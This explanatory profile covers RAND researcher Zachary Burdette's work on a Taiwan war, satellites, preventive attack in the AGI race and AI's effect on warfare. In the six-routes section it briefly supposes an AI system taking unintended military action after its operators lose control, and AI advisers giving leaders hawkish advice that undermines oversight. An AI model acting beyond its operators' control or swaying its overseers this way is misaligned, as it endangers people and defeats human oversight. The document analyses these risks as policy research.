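# Zachary Burdette: a RAND political scientist's work on AI, war and the military balance

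## Training in security studies and the move to RAND, to 2025

Zachary Burdette is a political scientist at RAND, a US nonprofit that does policy research for government and other clients. Burdette specializes in security studies, the part of political science concerned with war, military power and how states protect themselves. Since 2025 Burdette has written with RAND colleagues about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, and about military uses of AI more widely. They have examined whether the race to AGI could start a war and how AI might change the way wars are fought. Both questions depend on the balance of power, which is the division of military and economic strength among rival states.

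Burdette came to AI from conventional military analysis, including work on how a war over Taiwan might go, how it might end, and how much the United States would suffer if it lost its satellites. The habits of that work carry over to the AI papers. When other people find a weapon terrifying, Burdette tends to ask how many there are, how fast they work, and what the victim could do instead.

### Georgetown, MIT and RAND

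The undated author page *Zachary Burdette* on Lawfare, a website on law and national security, lists an internship in national security at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and a master's degree in progress in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program, with a concentration in military operations. By October 2016, Burdette was compiling Lawfare's weekly roundup of its own articles. The roundups summarized other people's writing, so they don't show Burdette's own opinions.

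Burdette earned a doctorate in MIT's Security Studies Program, which teaches graduate students alongside visiting military fellows and takes the practical side of war seriously. On a programme trip to Britain and France in March 2025, students took part in loading exercises and toured the Normandy beaches with a military historian. Loading ships and getting troops across beaches are also central problems in Burdette's Taiwan work. The programme listed Burdette among its three new PhDs that summer, but its announcement gives no dissertation titles. Burdette researched the long article on satellites during the doctorate but does not describe it as part of the dissertation. The article thanks "especially Owen Cote", an MIT scholar whose assessment of American and Chinese undersea forces it uses.

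In June 2024, while still a doctoral candidate, Burdette was a predoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and an adjunct researcher at RAND. By spring 2025 Burdette was an associate political scientist at RAND, and still held that title in January 2026, when MIT publicised *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), which Burdette wrote with colleagues.

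Burdette's earlier co-authors mostly specialise in defence planning or Asia. Jacob Heim, a senior RAND researcher with degrees in international relations and mathematics, once served in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga works on Asian security and holds a degree in Chinese language. Miranda Priebe, another MIT political science PhD, has studied deterrence, alliances and dispersed air operations. RAND lists a report by Priebe, Burdette and Scott Behmer on how NATO allies might respond if the United States pulled back from Europe.

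### How a war with China might end

In early 2024 RAND published a paper by Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga on American "theories of victory" in a war with China. According to a blog's reprint of the preface, *US Military Theories of Victory for a War with the PRC* (2024), the Department of the Air Force commissioned the study, and the research ran from October 2021 to September 2022. RAND says its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions of its clients and sponsors. The same year, Lee (2024) cited the paper in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission on whether a campaign of denial could work.

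Heim, Burdette and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) made the case for a general audience that June in *Denial Is the Worst Except for All the Others*. They use "theory of victory" to mean a causal story about how to defeat an adversary, including the conditions under which the enemy will stop fighting and how to bring them about. The Allies defeated Germany in 1945 by destroying its ability to fight. That approach fails against a nuclear power, because a state whose army has lost can still annihilate the winner. The United States would therefore have to persuade Beijing to stop fighting while it was still able to continue.

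One way to persuade China is to make the war more harmful to it, by blockading its trade, say, or bombing its industry. The article's main objection is what the three call the "Goldilocks challenge". A target has to matter enough to China that losing it outweighs Taiwan, but not so much that China retaliates with nuclear weapons or widespread attacks on the American homeland. China values Taiwan so highly that few targets, if any, meet both conditions. Their best evidence is a 1980 Pentagon debate over how to keep the Soviet Union out of Iran. The joint staff doubted that it could stop an invasion and proposed hitting Soviet targets elsewhere. When asked to name "what escalation and where", it could find no target that would change Soviet calculations without causing a major escalation.

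Time is also a problem, because China might take Taiwan in weeks or a few months, while a blockade needs many months or years to do the most damage. NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo took 78 days to work against a far weaker country. Beijing would also have to believe that the attacks would stop once it gave in, which would be hard for leaders who might think the real aim was to overthrow them.

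The alternative is denial, in which American and allied forces would sink the ships and shoot down the aircraft carrying Chinese troops to Taiwan until Beijing concluded that it could not take the island and that more fighting would not help. War aims would stay narrow, with Taiwan keeping its de facto independence and nobody demanding that China renounce its claim. The authors point to the Falklands War, which Argentina ended after it saw that it could not hold the islands, and in which Britain did not insist that Argentina renounce its claim. If China fights on after a failed invasion, they argue, it will have few plausible routes to victory, and the United States can still turn to punishment as a last resort. They also reject the objection that China has grown too strong for denial, because amphibious assaults are very hard, China has no real experience of them, and the United States keeps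 an edge under the sea and in long-range strike.

The case against punishment is stronger than the case for denial. It rests on several episodes and a mechanism that is easy to follow, while the case for denial relies on the Falklands, where the losing side had no nuclear weapons. The argument is by elimination, as the title more or less indicates. Burdette's next publication adds a difficulty by accepting that defeating the invasion might require strikes on ports, airfields and radars in mainland China. Such strikes still count as denial because the targets serve the invasion, but Beijing might not distinguish them from punishment during a war, and the restraint that makes denial attractive depends on Beijing doing so.

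### What satellites are worth in a war over Taiwan

Burdette's *The U.S.-China Military Balance in Space* (2025), a solo article in *International Security*, addresses a fear that American defence analysts have voiced since China destroyed a satellite with a missile in 2007. They worry that the American military depends on satellites for nearly everything and that China can shoot them down, so a "space Pearl Harbor" could leave American forces unable to see or communicate. Burdette thinks the danger is real but overstated, and he analyses it in terms of dependence and resilience. Dependence is how much worse American forces would do at a particular mission without satellites, given whatever else they could use. Resilience is how well whole networks of satellites, rather than single ones, would keep working under attack.

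The method, campaign analysis, involves picking a specific war, working out what each side has to accomplish, and estimating whether it could. Burdette draws a comparison with Iranian threats to oil supplies, where showing that a missile can hit a tanker does not show how much oil the world would lose. Priebe had co-written a study of that question in 2011, and Burdette uses it again for the arithmetic of missile accuracy.

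Sinking China's troop transports is the most important mission in the defence of Taiwan, and it depends moderately on American space systems. The transports have to load at known ports, cross a narrow strait and unload at one of about a dozen suitable beaches, so US forces would have a much smaller area to search than the whole Pacific. Submarines can find and sink ships with their own sensors and torpedoes. RAND estimated in 2017 that two submarine patrols in the strait would destroy an average of five transports a day. At that rate, China would lose half of its 78 military transports in eight days and three quarters in twelve. Burdette adds that China's forces have improved a good deal since 2017, which makes the estimate less reassuring.

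Hunting mobile missile launchers in mainland China depends most on satellites, while air combat depends on them least because fighters rely mainly on their own radar and on airborne warning aircraft. Burdette advises against attempting the launcher hunt. The United States had no confirmed kills of Iraq's Scud launchers in the Gulf War, and China has hundreds of launchers that it can hide.

The serious weakness is GPS. Missiles carry a backup, inertial navigation, which tracks the weapon's own movements, but small errors build up the longer it flies. Analysts measure accuracy by circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the shots land. On the usual assumption about how shots scatter, the chance of a direct hit on a target of radius r is

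P = 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²)

One American cruise missile has a CEP of under 13 metres with GPS working, so it would hit a target 25 metres in radius more than nine times in ten. If drift pushes the CEP to 50 metres, the chance falls to about 16 percent, and the United States would need to fire about fourteen missiles for a nine-in-ten chance of at least one hit. Recent wargames suggest that it would run short of long-range missiles quickly in any case. The severity of the drift is hard to estimate because little public information exists on the quality of these backups, or on the seekers that help some missiles find the target at the end of their flight. Burdette calls it a problem of "high uncertainty and high risk".

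On resilience, the article compares five ways of attacking satellites (missiles fired from the ground, hostile satellites, jamming, lasers and cyberattacks) by what they can reach, how many targets they can handle and how quickly. Burdette judges ground-launched missiles to be deadly but limited. They can reach low orbit in 5 to 15 minutes, too fast for most satellites to dodge, but China's ability to hit the higher orbits, where GPS sits, is probably still experimental. The missiles are also losing their price advantage. Burdette guesses that a Chinese interceptor costs $5–11 million, compared with roughly $2–5.6 million for a Starlink communications satellite, including launch. Even if China destroyed ten satellites a day, it would need almost two years to destroy SpaceX's alone, and the debris would endanger China's own satellites.

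That last figure makes the American position look somewhat better than it is. SpaceX owned 6,866 of the 7,111 commercial American communications satellites in Burdette's count for 2024. Reconnaissance satellites, which find ships, numbered only 373 across civil, commercial and military owners. At the same rate of ten a day, they would last a little over five weeks. That is still longer than the twelve days in the submarine estimate, and nobody outside China knows whether it has nearly enough interceptors. But five weeks would be short in a long war, which the article on denial treats as quite possible.

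The concentration in one company also matters for cyberattacks. Burdette points out that these get harder as the number of separate networks grows, but not as more satellites join the same network. By that reasoning, thousands of satellites run by one firm are a much smaller obstacle to a hacker than to a missile crew. Russia's cyberattack on the satellite company Viasat succeeded in 2022, though attacks on SpaceX have achieved little since. Burdette recognises the dependence on private firms and wants wartime access agreements with them, along with a military constellation that was still being launched when the article appeared.

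The article's sharpest disagreement is with Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich, who argued in the same journal in 2016 that defending satellites is "impractical in the long term". They expected this vulnerability to hurt China too, confining its precision strikes to within 400–600 kilometres of its coast. Burdette argues that large constellations are hard to destroy, and that China's will be as well. China went from 36 satellites in 2010 to more than 1,000 in 2024, almost 500 of them for reconnaissance. This resilience helps protect American satellites but leaves American ships and air bases more exposed to attack, so Burdette recommends fooling China's satellites with decoys rather than trying to shoot them all down.

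Other recommendations foreshadow the later work on AI. Burdette wants large numbers of drones that can find targets and relay messages when satellites cannot. He also favours mission command, in which superiors set the goal and subordinates decide how to reach it, because units that lose contact with headquarters would otherwise stall. In *Rebalancing the Final Frontier*, published in India's World, a reviewer called the article "methodologically sharp", which is fair on the whole. It is most persuasive on how hard a quick Chinese knockout would be, and least persuasive on GPS, where public evidence is lacking.

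### Toward artificial general intelligence

In early 2025, while the satellite article was awaiting publication, Burdette's RAND colleagues Jim Mitre and Joel Predd described five hard national security problems that AGI might pose. It might produce a sudden "wonder weapon", or shift the balance of power more gradually through its effects on economies and armed forces. It might help people without expertise build weapons of mass destruction. It might become an actor in its own right. And the pursuit of AGI might make the world less stable, whatever the technology turned out to do. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence works on questions of this kind.

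Burdette's papers on preventive attack and on AI in warfare fit mainly under the shift in power and the instability, and the earlier satellite article dealt with both on a smaller scale. That article ends with the worry that China might attack American satellites in the mistaken belief that this would decide the war, an example of how leaders' expectations of a weapon can lead to conflict even when those expectations are wrong.

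## 2025: could the race to AGI lead to war?

In 2025 Burdette began writing with Hiwot Demelash about how AI might cause a war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assumed that rapid progress toward AGI would continue and considered what governments might do to each other as a result. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. If war comes, they think a state is more likely to start it to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

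Their subject is preventive attack, which means using force now to stop a feared shift in the balance of power later. A preemptive attack, by contrast, is one a state launches because it believes an enemy is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed near the border. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, since Iraq had no nuclear weapon. After September 11, 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential adversaries before they attacked, and RAND studied both kinds of strategy through its Air Force research programme. An attack on an AI project would nearly always be preventive, because training a model does not mean a country is about to invade anyone. The attacker would be acting on a forecast and would often have time to try something else first.

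RAND published the working paper as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The findings stayed the same except for one word in the abstract. The working paper says "preventive war" is relatively more likely when a state wants to preserve a monopoly, while the RAND version says "preventive attacks" are. Both describe the probability of war as low. The change matters because an attack need not lead to a war. Iraq, already fighting Iran, did not go to war with Israel after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, and a government might likewise sabotage or bomb a data centre without starting a war. The RAND abstract therefore doesn't support the claim that states will leave each other's data centres alone.

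### Four variables

Burdette and Demelash think the pressure to attack depends on four things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quoted all four from the RAND version in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI*.

One factor is how large, fast and lasting leaders expect the shift in power to be. The danger is greatest when they expect AGI to bring both "explosive growth and decisive military advantages" and a lasting lead for whoever develops or adopts it first. If AGI spreads slowly through economies and armies, a state that is behind can hope to catch up.

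Another question is whether a preventive strategy would work. An attack that delays a rival by six months is worth much less than one that ends its programme. Bombing a data centre destroys buildings and chips, but the researchers keep their knowledge, and copies of the trained model may be stored elsewhere.

An attack by the United States or China on the other would also risk nuclear war. The "Goldilocks challenge" from Burdette's work on Taiwan applies here too, because a data centre important enough to bomb may also be important enough for its owner to escalate in response.

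The last variable is how inevitable leaders think conflict is. They might expect the stronger rival to attack them, or to make intolerable demands without fighting. A government that expects life under a stronger rival to be tolerable has much less reason to attack that rival. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 partly because British leaders did not believe that the two countries would go to war.

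All four variables concern what leaders believe, and leaders can go to war over a false belief. In Burdette and Demelash's worst case, leaders believe that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, and that force can prevent this without setting off a general war that would destroy them anyway. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice" and go to war.

### Why a rising state cannot simply promise to behave

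The working paper cites a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight when war is so wasteful that some peaceful bargain should leave both sides better off. Part of his answer is the commitment problem. A rising state may offer generous terms today, but nothing forces it to honour them once it is stronger.

An invented example, with numbers that come neither from Fearon nor from Burdette and Demelash, shows how this can produce a war that nobody wants. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 today and 1 again tomorrow, and whoever wins a war today keeps both. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 today but only 0.2 tomorrow. War costs it 0.3. If it fights now, it can expect

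0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3

If the declining state waits, the most its rival can give it today is all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Fighting tomorrow would be worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the declining state could not credibly threaten to fight, and its rival would not need to offer it anything. Waiting therefore yields at most 1, and the declining state attacks even though its rival would have handed over all of today's prize. If war costs 0.7 instead, fighting today yields 0.9, and any offer above 0.9 today keeps the peace.

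Suppose war still costs 0.3, but a defeated rival rebuilds half the time and takes back tomorrow's prize. Fighting is then worth 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.9, and waiting is better again. If the declining state instead trusts its rival to leave it 0.4 of tomorrow's prize out of goodwill, waiting could be worth as much as 1.4.

The example also suggests why a state that already has AGI might be more likely to attack than one that fears a rival's monopoly. A state with AGI is strong today but expects to lose its edge when others catch up, like the state with the 0.8 chance of winning. A state that fears a rival's monopoly is more likely to start near parity. At even odds, fighting yields 0.5 × 2 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is less than the rival could offer today, no matter how much weaker the state expects to become. The state with AGI also knows what AGI can do, while the state that is behind has to guess.

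This result depends on tomorrow mattering no more than today, but people who expect a great deal from AGI think tomorrow will matter far more. If tomorrow's prize is worth 3, the state at parity can expect 0.5 × 4 − 0.3 = 1.7 from fighting now. Waiting gives it at most 1.3, which is today's whole prize plus the 0.3 that its threat to fight would be worth tomorrow, so it attacks. The claim that monopolists are likelier attackers is therefore reasonable but not very robust, because either side could attack if it believed the stakes were high enough.

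### What leaders believe, and where the computers are

Clark took this point about belief further than Burdette and Demelash did. Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI depends mainly on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology will transform the world. People who advise governments could therefore make a preventive attack more likely by explaining to officials how powerful AI might become. Clark does not think the obvious reply, that it would be crazy to keep officials uninformed, resolves this problem.

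Clark describes a real problem but leaves out most of the framework. A president could be entirely convinced about AGI and still decide that bombing Chinese data centres would not stop China, or would start a nuclear war. Advisers can explain how little a strike would achieve as well as how powerful AGI might be.

Burdette and Demelash want data centers built so that the second lesson holds. If building AGI requires enormous computing power, they recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", so that no small group of sites is critical. An attacker would then have to hit more targets, each better protected, to achieve a smaller effect. Burdette had earlier applied the same reasoning to satellite networks.

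Other RAND researchers have since built a wider strategy around resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

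Hardening an AI programme makes it a less tempting target, but it also makes the programme more alarming to a frightened rival, who would no longer be able to interrupt the shift in power. If the hardening takes years, the rival may see those years as its last chance to act. Burdette and Demelash's advice is probably still right, since a few exposed sites give an attacker the best hope of quick success, but it would be safer to spread the sites out early than during a crisis.

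### Six routes from AI to war

Preventive attack is only one way AI might lead to war. Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six in a 2025 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't". According to RAND's summary, they concluded that none is likely to trigger a major war directly, because the things that restrained states in the past still do. Leaders tend to manage crises rather than escalate them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions and human oversight also help. These restraints work better against some of the six than others.

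A shift in the balance of power could persuade leaders that they have a new opportunity for aggression. Even if AI made a rival's economy boom, nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent against invading countries that have them, such as Russia and China. Nuclear deterrence offers less protection to places like Taiwan, which has no nuclear weapons and depends on what others would risk to defend it.

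A leader who considers preventive war out of fear of decline still has to find an attack that would work without causing the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

AI could also reduce casualties and material losses in war, for example if machines took over tasks that now get soldiers killed. Leaders might then be more willing to consider aggression. But having fewer soldiers at the front doesn't reduce the risk of nuclear retaliation, so this worry applies most to wars against weak states.

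Economic and social upheaval might tempt leaders to direct public anger at a foreign enemy. Political scientists call this diversionary war, and the evidence that it is common is mixed. A government struggling with mass unemployment has good reasons not to fight a serious opponent, although it might pick a quarrel it expects to control and then lose control of it.

An AI system might take unintended military action, either by accident or because its operators had lost control of it. A major war would usually follow only if leaders on at least one side chose to escalate, and they would have some chance to find out what had happened. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. This example is reassuring only if someone with similar judgment still reviews such warnings and has time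 to think.

Finally, AI tools that help leaders make decisions could give them wrong or very hawkish advice. Human oversight, the natural safeguard, is weakest here because bad advice does harm by changing the overseer's mind. Past restraint is also less reassuring for this route than for the other five, because the leaders who showed it had human advisers.

The article's conclusion is also narrower than its optimistic title. "Unlikely to directly trigger a major war" does not rule out smaller wars, or AI worsening a crisis that began over something else. Small risks can also add up. Six independent dangers, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a great-power war, would together create a chance of about 11 percent, which most people would not call negligible.

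### The argument over sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to be much more willing to act. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, they proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a counterpart to nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. In theory, that expectation deters states from making the bid.

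*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and colleagues at the high extreme of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and "Burdette et al." at the low extreme, citing the *Bulletin* article rather than the paper with Demelash, which also rates war unlikely. The two camps are forecasting slightly different things. Supporters of MAIM hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary, and much of what they have in mind would fall short of war.

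Burdette's RAND colleagues criticized the proposal in a commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr, 2026) restated their main objections. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argue that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state has little reason to risk war over an attack that cannot succeed, so these objections weaken MAIM as a deterrent and support Burdette's low estimate. They are less persuasive against covert sabotage, which needs neither hundreds of missiles nor a public justification.

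MAIM also conflicts with Burdette and Demelash's advice to harden and disperse data centres, because deterrence by sabotage requires each side's AI projects to stay vulnerable. A government has to choose which to rely on, and resilience has the advantage that it does not depend on a rival interpreting a threat correctly.

Patell and Guest are more interested in the fourth of Burdette and Demelash's variables, the belief that conflict is coming anyway. They ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the lasting ability to get its way by every instrument of power. Their options include public promises, rules requiring AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty and, much more speculatively, weapons that stay locked until someone attacks. Promises are the weakest of these. In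 their formal model, a promise restrains an aggressive government only if breaking it costs at least as much as domination would gain. Intentions can change as well. If there is a probability p that a restrained America turns aggressive once it has the advantage, an adversary stays at peace only when

p ≤ c / V

where c is the cost of a preventive war to the adversary and V is its loss if America dominates it. If domination would be ten times as bad as war, a chance of more than 10 percent is enough to make the adversary attack.

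That looks alarming beside Burdette's estimate, but the model assumes that a preventive war always removes the danger. If an attack works only a quarter of the time and a failed one leaves the danger unchanged, the threshold rises from 10 to 40 percent. Much of the disagreement between the extremes of this debate may therefore depend on whether attacks on AI programmes would work, a military question of the kind Burdette usually answers with campaign analysis. Nobody in this debate has yet done a comparably detailed campaign analysis for data centres.

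RAND has no single view. One of its papers, which an Argentine defence university posted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, and treats the incentives for preventive action as a serious danger both before and after AGI appears. Its author thinks uncertainty about AGI could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also make leaders reluctant to take that risk when they cannot measure the danger. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon, Mueller and other contributors considered whether the worst risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed of the race itself.

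In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The strikes showed that a state at war will treat commercial computing as a military target. They are weak evidence about preventive attack, because the fighting had already begun and the sites were in small countries within easy reach of Iranian weapons. Mazarr, by contrast, had in mind hundreds of targets in the homeland of a nuclear-armed state.

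A proposal published the same year is closer to the case that Burdette and Demelash studied. An analyst named Stokes argued that if a surprise breakthrough brought China to AGI first, or close to it, the US government should consider extreme measures, including military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system, possibly before China had finished it. This would be an attack to prevent a rival's monopoly, the kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively less likely. Stokes accepted that American agencies would first have to work out which facilities to hit, which weapons to use, and what the strikes might set off. If Mazarr is right about the number of targets, a president who asked for such a plan would probably be dissatisfied with it.

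## 2026: how AI could change the way wars are fought

The argument over bombing data centres mostly treats armed forces as they are today. In January 2026 Burdette, with Heitzenrater, Frelinger and four other RAND colleagues (2026), examined how AI might change those forces. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* assumes that AI will remove human brainpower as a bottleneck, so that armed forces would no longer run short of pilots, analysts or planners. It considers what would still limit them.

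Burdette and his co-authors break warfare into four "building block" competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offence versus cyber defence. For each, they ask which side AI would help. A claim that AI will help the hider more than the finder is specific enough to be proved wrong, unlike a claim that AI will transform war. The drawback is that the framework isn't tied to a particular war, so it can suggest which side AI would help but not by how much. In the satellite article, by contrast, Burdette could estimate how many days American submarines would need to sink half of China's transports. He and his co-authors call their assessment of AI preliminary.

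### Quantity versus quality

For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of very good, very expensive weapons. The authors expect AI to favour larger numbers of cheaper ones. Unlike a crewed fighter, a robotic one needs no cockpit, ejection seat, life support or pilot with long training, and an air force could store it for years with occasional tests, as it does missiles. It could also be what planners call attritable, meaning cheap enough that they can accept losing many of them.

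To work out how many cheap aircraft would offset a few good ones, the authors use Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War. Suppose A aircraft of quality a fight B aircraft of quality b, where quality is the rate at which one aircraft destroys enemies. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting and how good they are:

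dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

These equations imply that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers, and the side with more strength wins. Numbers are squared because each extra aircraft adds a shooter and gives the enemy another target. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an Army War College article, explains that doubling a force makes it four times as strong, while doubling its lethality only doubles its strength.

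If 100 aircraft of quality 3 fight 200 of quality 1, the smaller force has a strength of 3 × 100² = 30,000 and the larger has 1 × 200² = 40,000. The larger force wins with √(40,000 − 30,000) = 100 aircraft left.

ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* recounts a historical case used by Burdette and his coauthors, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter. The jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Three Mustangs per jet would make the two sides even, because 3² = 9. At those odds each jet still shoots down Mustangs as fast as before but faces three times as much fire, so the Germans lose a jet for every three Mustangs rather than every nine, and both sides run out together. Burdette and his coauthors suggest that nine to one is probably about the best any air force could manage against a sophisticated opponent,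 but one aircraft from 1945 is thin evidence for that.

AI could make it cheaper for an air force to rely on numbers. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. An air force that needed three robots to offset each J-20 would then spend about 64 percent as much as its opponent. In the past, the side that relied on numbers had to spend more. But if the Pentagon kept adding better sensors and engines until each robot cost half as much as a J-20, three of them would cost 50 percent more than the jet.

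Lanchester's law also assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at the enemy throughout the fight. If the 200 cheap aircraft in the example arrive in two waves of 100, the 100 good aircraft defeat both waves and have about 58 left. If the fight breaks up into duels, the extra cheap aircraft have to wait their turn, so strength rises only in proportion to numbers, and the good aircraft win with a strength of 300 to 200. Stealth is a more serious problem, because drones that cannot detect a fighter cannot shoot at it, however many there are. A cheap drone without the range to reach Taiwan from a safe base also adds nothing to the American total.

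On land, the case for large numbers of cheap weapons is already strong. The political scientist Michael Horowitz coined the term "precise mass" for cheap one-way drones that hit as accurately as expensive cruise missiles once did. According to Foreign Policy's *How to Adapt in an Era of Algorithm Warfare* (2026), a soldier can knock out a $5 million tank by steering an off-the-shelf drone with a $500 payload into it. That comparison leaves out the cost of the drone itself and of all the drones that miss or that jammers bring down, but even a hundred payloads per tank would cost only $50,000. Defenders therefore have reason to look for equally cheap ways of shooting drones down, and the square law doesn't show whether they or the attackers will come out ahead.

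### Hiding versus finding

The RAND authors doubt that AI will make the battlefield transparent, as some people expect, though they accept that software can combine satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals faster than any human staff. They expect armies to build what they call "fog of war machines", AI systems that manage deception. Such a system could move troops when no satellite is overhead, broadcast fake radio traffic and direct swarms of decoys so that the enemy can't tell which of the tanks it sees are real. It might also reveal a real unit now and then to add to the confusion.

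A hypothetical example shows why decoys work. Suppose an army's software flags 90 percent of real missile launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of decoys. Against 10 launchers and 100 decoys, it lists 9 launchers and 10 decoys, so about half of the missiles fired at those targets hit real launchers. Against 1,000 decoys, it lists 9 launchers and 100 decoys, and about eleven in twelve missiles are wasted. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 percent would bring the list back to 9 launchers and 10 decoys. The side using decoys therefore gains if they get cheaper faster than sensors get better at recognising them, which the authors expect to happen.

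One of their reasons is that combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means that nobody knows a method that is both exact and fast in every case. This supports their view less than it seems to, because programs often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, and placing hundreds of decoys well is a hard optimisation problem too. Their better reason is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. If a decoy and a launcher give off the same signals, more computing power won't tell them apart.

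Military deception has often depended on talented amateurs. Famous successes include the phantom armies before D-Day and Operation Mincemeat, in which British officers planted false papers on a corpse. The authors think militaries could use AI to run deceptions continuously.

In a war over Taiwan, geography would limit how much deception could help China's invasion fleet. China could gain more from it on the mainland, where its mobile missile launchers are already very hard to find. The United States would have the most to gain at its air bases and at sea, where Burdette had already recommended decoys to counter China's growing number of reconnaissance satellites.

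### Centralized versus decentralized command

The authors expect armies that adopt AI to keep mission command, which leaves the choice of method to subordinates. They do not expect a single machine to direct everything or swarms to decide for themselves.

They argue that the main obstacle to central control is the difficulty of sharing information. A platoon knows what is behind the next ridge, and headquarters knows that another attack is about to begin thirty miles away, but neither can pass on everything it knows, particularly when the enemy is jamming the radio. AI could overcome the limits of a general's attention and help both levels make better use of what they know. But it does not restore lost communications, so each level still lacks some of what the other knows.

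*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, another Army War College article, has a scene showing how this might work. An AI system shows an officer named Shevchenko only what matters at that moment, which is that heat signatures in a ravine may indicate an artillery staging point. Shevchenko requests a strike through a combat system called DELTA, and it lands while analysts at headquarters are still reviewing the whole battlefield.

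One objection to the paper's case for mission command is that the connection that brings data to a junior officer also lets a general watch that officer. Where communications are good, AI could let senior commanders follow every unit at once, which could encourage them to interfere more. The case is strongest in a war against an enemy that can cut those connections, such as China. Mission command also gets more complicated when the subordinate is a machine. A lieutenant whose orders no longer make sense can usually work out what the commander would have wanted. Commanders would need similar confidence in an autonomous swarm before they let it out of contact.

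### Cyber offence versus cyber defence

The authors are more hopeful about cyber defence. Attackers now have a built-in advantage because they may need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. AI could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws.

How much that would help depends on how many flaws remain. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has an independent 2 percent chance of exploiting each one. The attacker's chance of getting in is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 50 flaws the chance is still 64 percent, and with ten it is 18 percent. But attackers will have AI as well. If it raises their chance against each flaw to 10 percent, ten flaws give them a 65 percent chance of getting in.

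So the forecast holds only if AI removes flaws much faster than it helps attackers exploit the remaining ones. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, found no consensus on which side has the advantage in cyberspace, though scholars appear to lean toward offence. Armed forces also keep old software in service for a long time, and better new code doesn't make that software safer until someone rewrites it.

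Burdette and his coauthors also warn that an attacker who takes over the AI program guarding a network may gain access to everything on it. Burdette's reasoning about satellite companies applies here too. If every network relies on the same AI program, one successful attack could expose them all, so a military would be safer using several different programs, even though it would have to pay for and maintain each one.

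### Mass and the competition with China

The authors advise the US military to look for ways to use AI that draw on "mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". They think this will be as much an organisational challenge as a technological one, and that the advantage may go to whichever side manages the transition best, which may not be the United States.

Mass is the most awkward part of this advice, because China is very good at mass production. If American and Chinese drones were equally good and China had twice as many, the square law would give China four times the strength. Layton, a fellow at the Griffith Asia Institute, describes the worry that a long war could favour China because American industry could not replace its losses quickly. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2026) argued that the United States once had large leads in stealth and precision weapons but cannot count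 on a similar lead in drones and AI.

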